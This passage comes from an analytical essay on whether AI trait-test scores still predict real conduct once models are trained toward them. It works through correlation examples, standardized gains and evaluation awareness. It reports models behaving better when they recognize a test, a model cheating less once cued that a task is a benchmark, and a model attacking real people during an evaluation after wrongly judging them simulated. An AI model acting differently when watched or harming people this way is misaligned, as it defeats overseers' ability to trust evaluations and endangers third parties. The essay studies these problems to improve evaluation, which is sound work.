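| 400 | 49 | 45 | 76 |
| 800 | 50 | 46 | 72 |

The gap between the two scores grows to 4 points, which is what the model gained from practicing those particular items. The 12-point rise on unseen items may or may not reflect greater honesty, and only the conduct results in the last column can show whether it does. Conduct improves for the first 200 steps and then gets worse, while both scores continue to rise. A developer who looked only at the scores would choose the copy trained for 800 steps, although the one trained for 200 behaves better.

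Across the five copies, trained score and conduct correlate at .56, which would be excellent for a trait measure. Most of the copies come from the part of the curve where score and conduct rose together, so the correlation doesn't show the decline at the end. A researcher has to look at the whole curve to see that decline.

The experiment needs many more tasks than models. Reliably distinguishing 76 percent from 72 percent takes about 1,900 tasks per copy, which is expensive but possible, whereas no one can produce 250 independent commercial models. Results also vary randomly between training runs, so each length of training needs several runs.

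Some copies should get the same amount of training on unrelated material, as in OpenAI's trait study, to show the effect of extra training alone. Even training unrelated to the trait can change how a model behaves in tests. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, describes a long reinforcement learning run in which a model's awareness of being evaluated rose from 2 percent at an early checkpoint to 20.6 percent at a late one.

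This design shows whether training a particular model stops its score from predicting its behavior, but it doesn't directly show whether a customer can still use scores to choose between companies. To study that, a researcher could repeat the experiment on many open models and randomly assign how long each is trained. This would imitate a market where some developers train toward the score much harder than others.

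### Comparing gains

When only one trained model exists, an evaluator can still compare its gain on the trait test with its gains on other evaluations, as Koretz and others did with school tests. OpenAI's trained model beat the comparison model by 20.1 percentage points on the trait test and by an average of 9.1 points on the 53 other evaluations. The ratio of the average gain on the other evaluations to the gain on the trait test is about .45. For the 16 evaluations based on real use, the average gain was 3.6 points and the ratio is .18.

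The evaluations aren't on a common scale, so the difference in gains doesn't necessarily mean that more than half of the improvement on the trait test failed to carry over. On the test of emotional reliance, the comparison model scored .825 and the trained model scored the maximum of 1.000, so the gain could not have been larger than 17.5 points. On corrigibility, one of the seven trained traits in the trait test, the comparison model scored .264 and had much more room to improve.

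The usual remedy is to divide each gain by the standard deviation of that evaluation's scores among models that had no trait training. If the standard deviations are 10 points on the trait test and 15 on the others, the gains are 2.0 and .6 standard deviations, and the ratio drops to .30. If they are instead 20 and 6 points, the gains are 1.0 and 1.5, and the training helped more on the other evaluations than on the trait test. Jagadeesh and colleagues report the gains without these standard deviations, but they put the scores of 13 models on a common scale to analyze correlations. OpenAI should therefore be able to calculate most of the standardized gains.

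Standardized gains still need a benchmark. Two tests of the same school subject should improve about equally if the learning is real, but a trait is only one influence on conduct, so a real gain in the trait need not raise conduct as much as the score. In the worked example, a real one-point rise in the trait raises the score by one point, or .82 of its standard deviation, and conduct by .50. The ratio of the conduct gain to the score gain is .61 (.50/.82) if the gain is entirely real, .31 if half of it is real, and zero if none of it is.

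An evaluator therefore needs to know how strongly trait and conduct were related before training. The average correlation for OpenAI's trait score is only .25, so a ratio of .45 would not indicate inflation if it remained the same after standardization. For now, the ratio is compatible with anything from considerable inflation to none.

### When models recognize the test of conduct

All these methods depend on models behaving similarly in tests and in use. If models can distinguish the two, training can improve their behavior in tests without improving it in use, and the criterion becomes an optimization target just as the score did.

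Suppose that in the worked example, whatever causes the uneven inflation (with its variance of 2) also improves a model's behavior in tests, by as much per point as the real trait would. The covariance between score and tested conduct is then .5 × 1 from the trait plus .5 × 2 from inflation, or 1.5. Tested conduct has a variance of 1 + .25 × 2 = 1.5, so

r = 1.5/√(3.5 × 1.5) = .65.

This is the same correlation that real gains in the trait produced earlier. The score would seem to have become a better predictor, even though its correlation with conduct outside tests had fallen to .27. Comparing gains would fail in the same way, because tested conduct would rise along with the score.

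Test recognition is now very common in the most capable models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests many of them before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an evaluation in 96 percent of cases in one test. This figure alone doesn't show that the model behaved better as a result, because it may have considered the possibility without acting on it.

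Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 comes closer to measuring an influence on behavior. An investigator examined the model's internal states, and a judge rated how far those states connected awareness of a test to the model's actions. The judge found a link to a concrete choice in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the company gives little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the behavior better or worse, or by how much.

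*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment in which two Claude models did a task that tempts them to take a forbidden shortcut, with and without an opening line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The line cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34 percent to 7 percent, but Fable 5.1's only from 57 percent to 53 percent. The gap between the models grew from 23 to 46 percentage points, so making the test obvious doubled the newer model's apparent advantage. The result comes from a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

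Models can learn to recognize tests without being trained to. OpenAI reports that o3 and newer models came to reason more about their situation during training meant to improve their capabilities. According to the FAR.AI talk, some alignment training at least doubled models' awareness of evaluation. Safety training could therefore improve both a model's dispositions and its ability to spot a safety test, and developers relying on the usual tests would attribute the effects of both to better dispositions.

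An evaluator can check for this by running each test with and without a cue that it is a test, as in the Fable experiment. If conduct improves with the cue, the criterion partly measures how well the model behaves for evaluators. But if conduct stays the same, the model may have recognized the test both times. This is a serious possibility when a model considers whether it is being tested in 96 percent of cases. Reading the model's reasoning can help, although *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that let evaluators monitor models are weakening, some faster than expected.

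Misconduct in a test is more informative than good conduct. In July 2026, during an AISI cybersecurity evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues reproduced the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in cases where, when asked directly, it answered that the attack would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators treat such behavior as important evidence even when the model reasons that nothing is real. A model that misbehaves because it wrongly believes it is in a test can misbehave for the same reason in deployment.

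The best criterion is therefore conduct in settings that give the model no sign of a test, such as real conversations or a company's ordinary programming work. OpenAI's 16 evaluations based on real use approximate such settings. Developers hold most of the data on such conduct, and privacy limits what they can share. An outside evaluator checking whether a trait score still predicts conduct will therefore usually need the cooperation of the company that optimized for that score.
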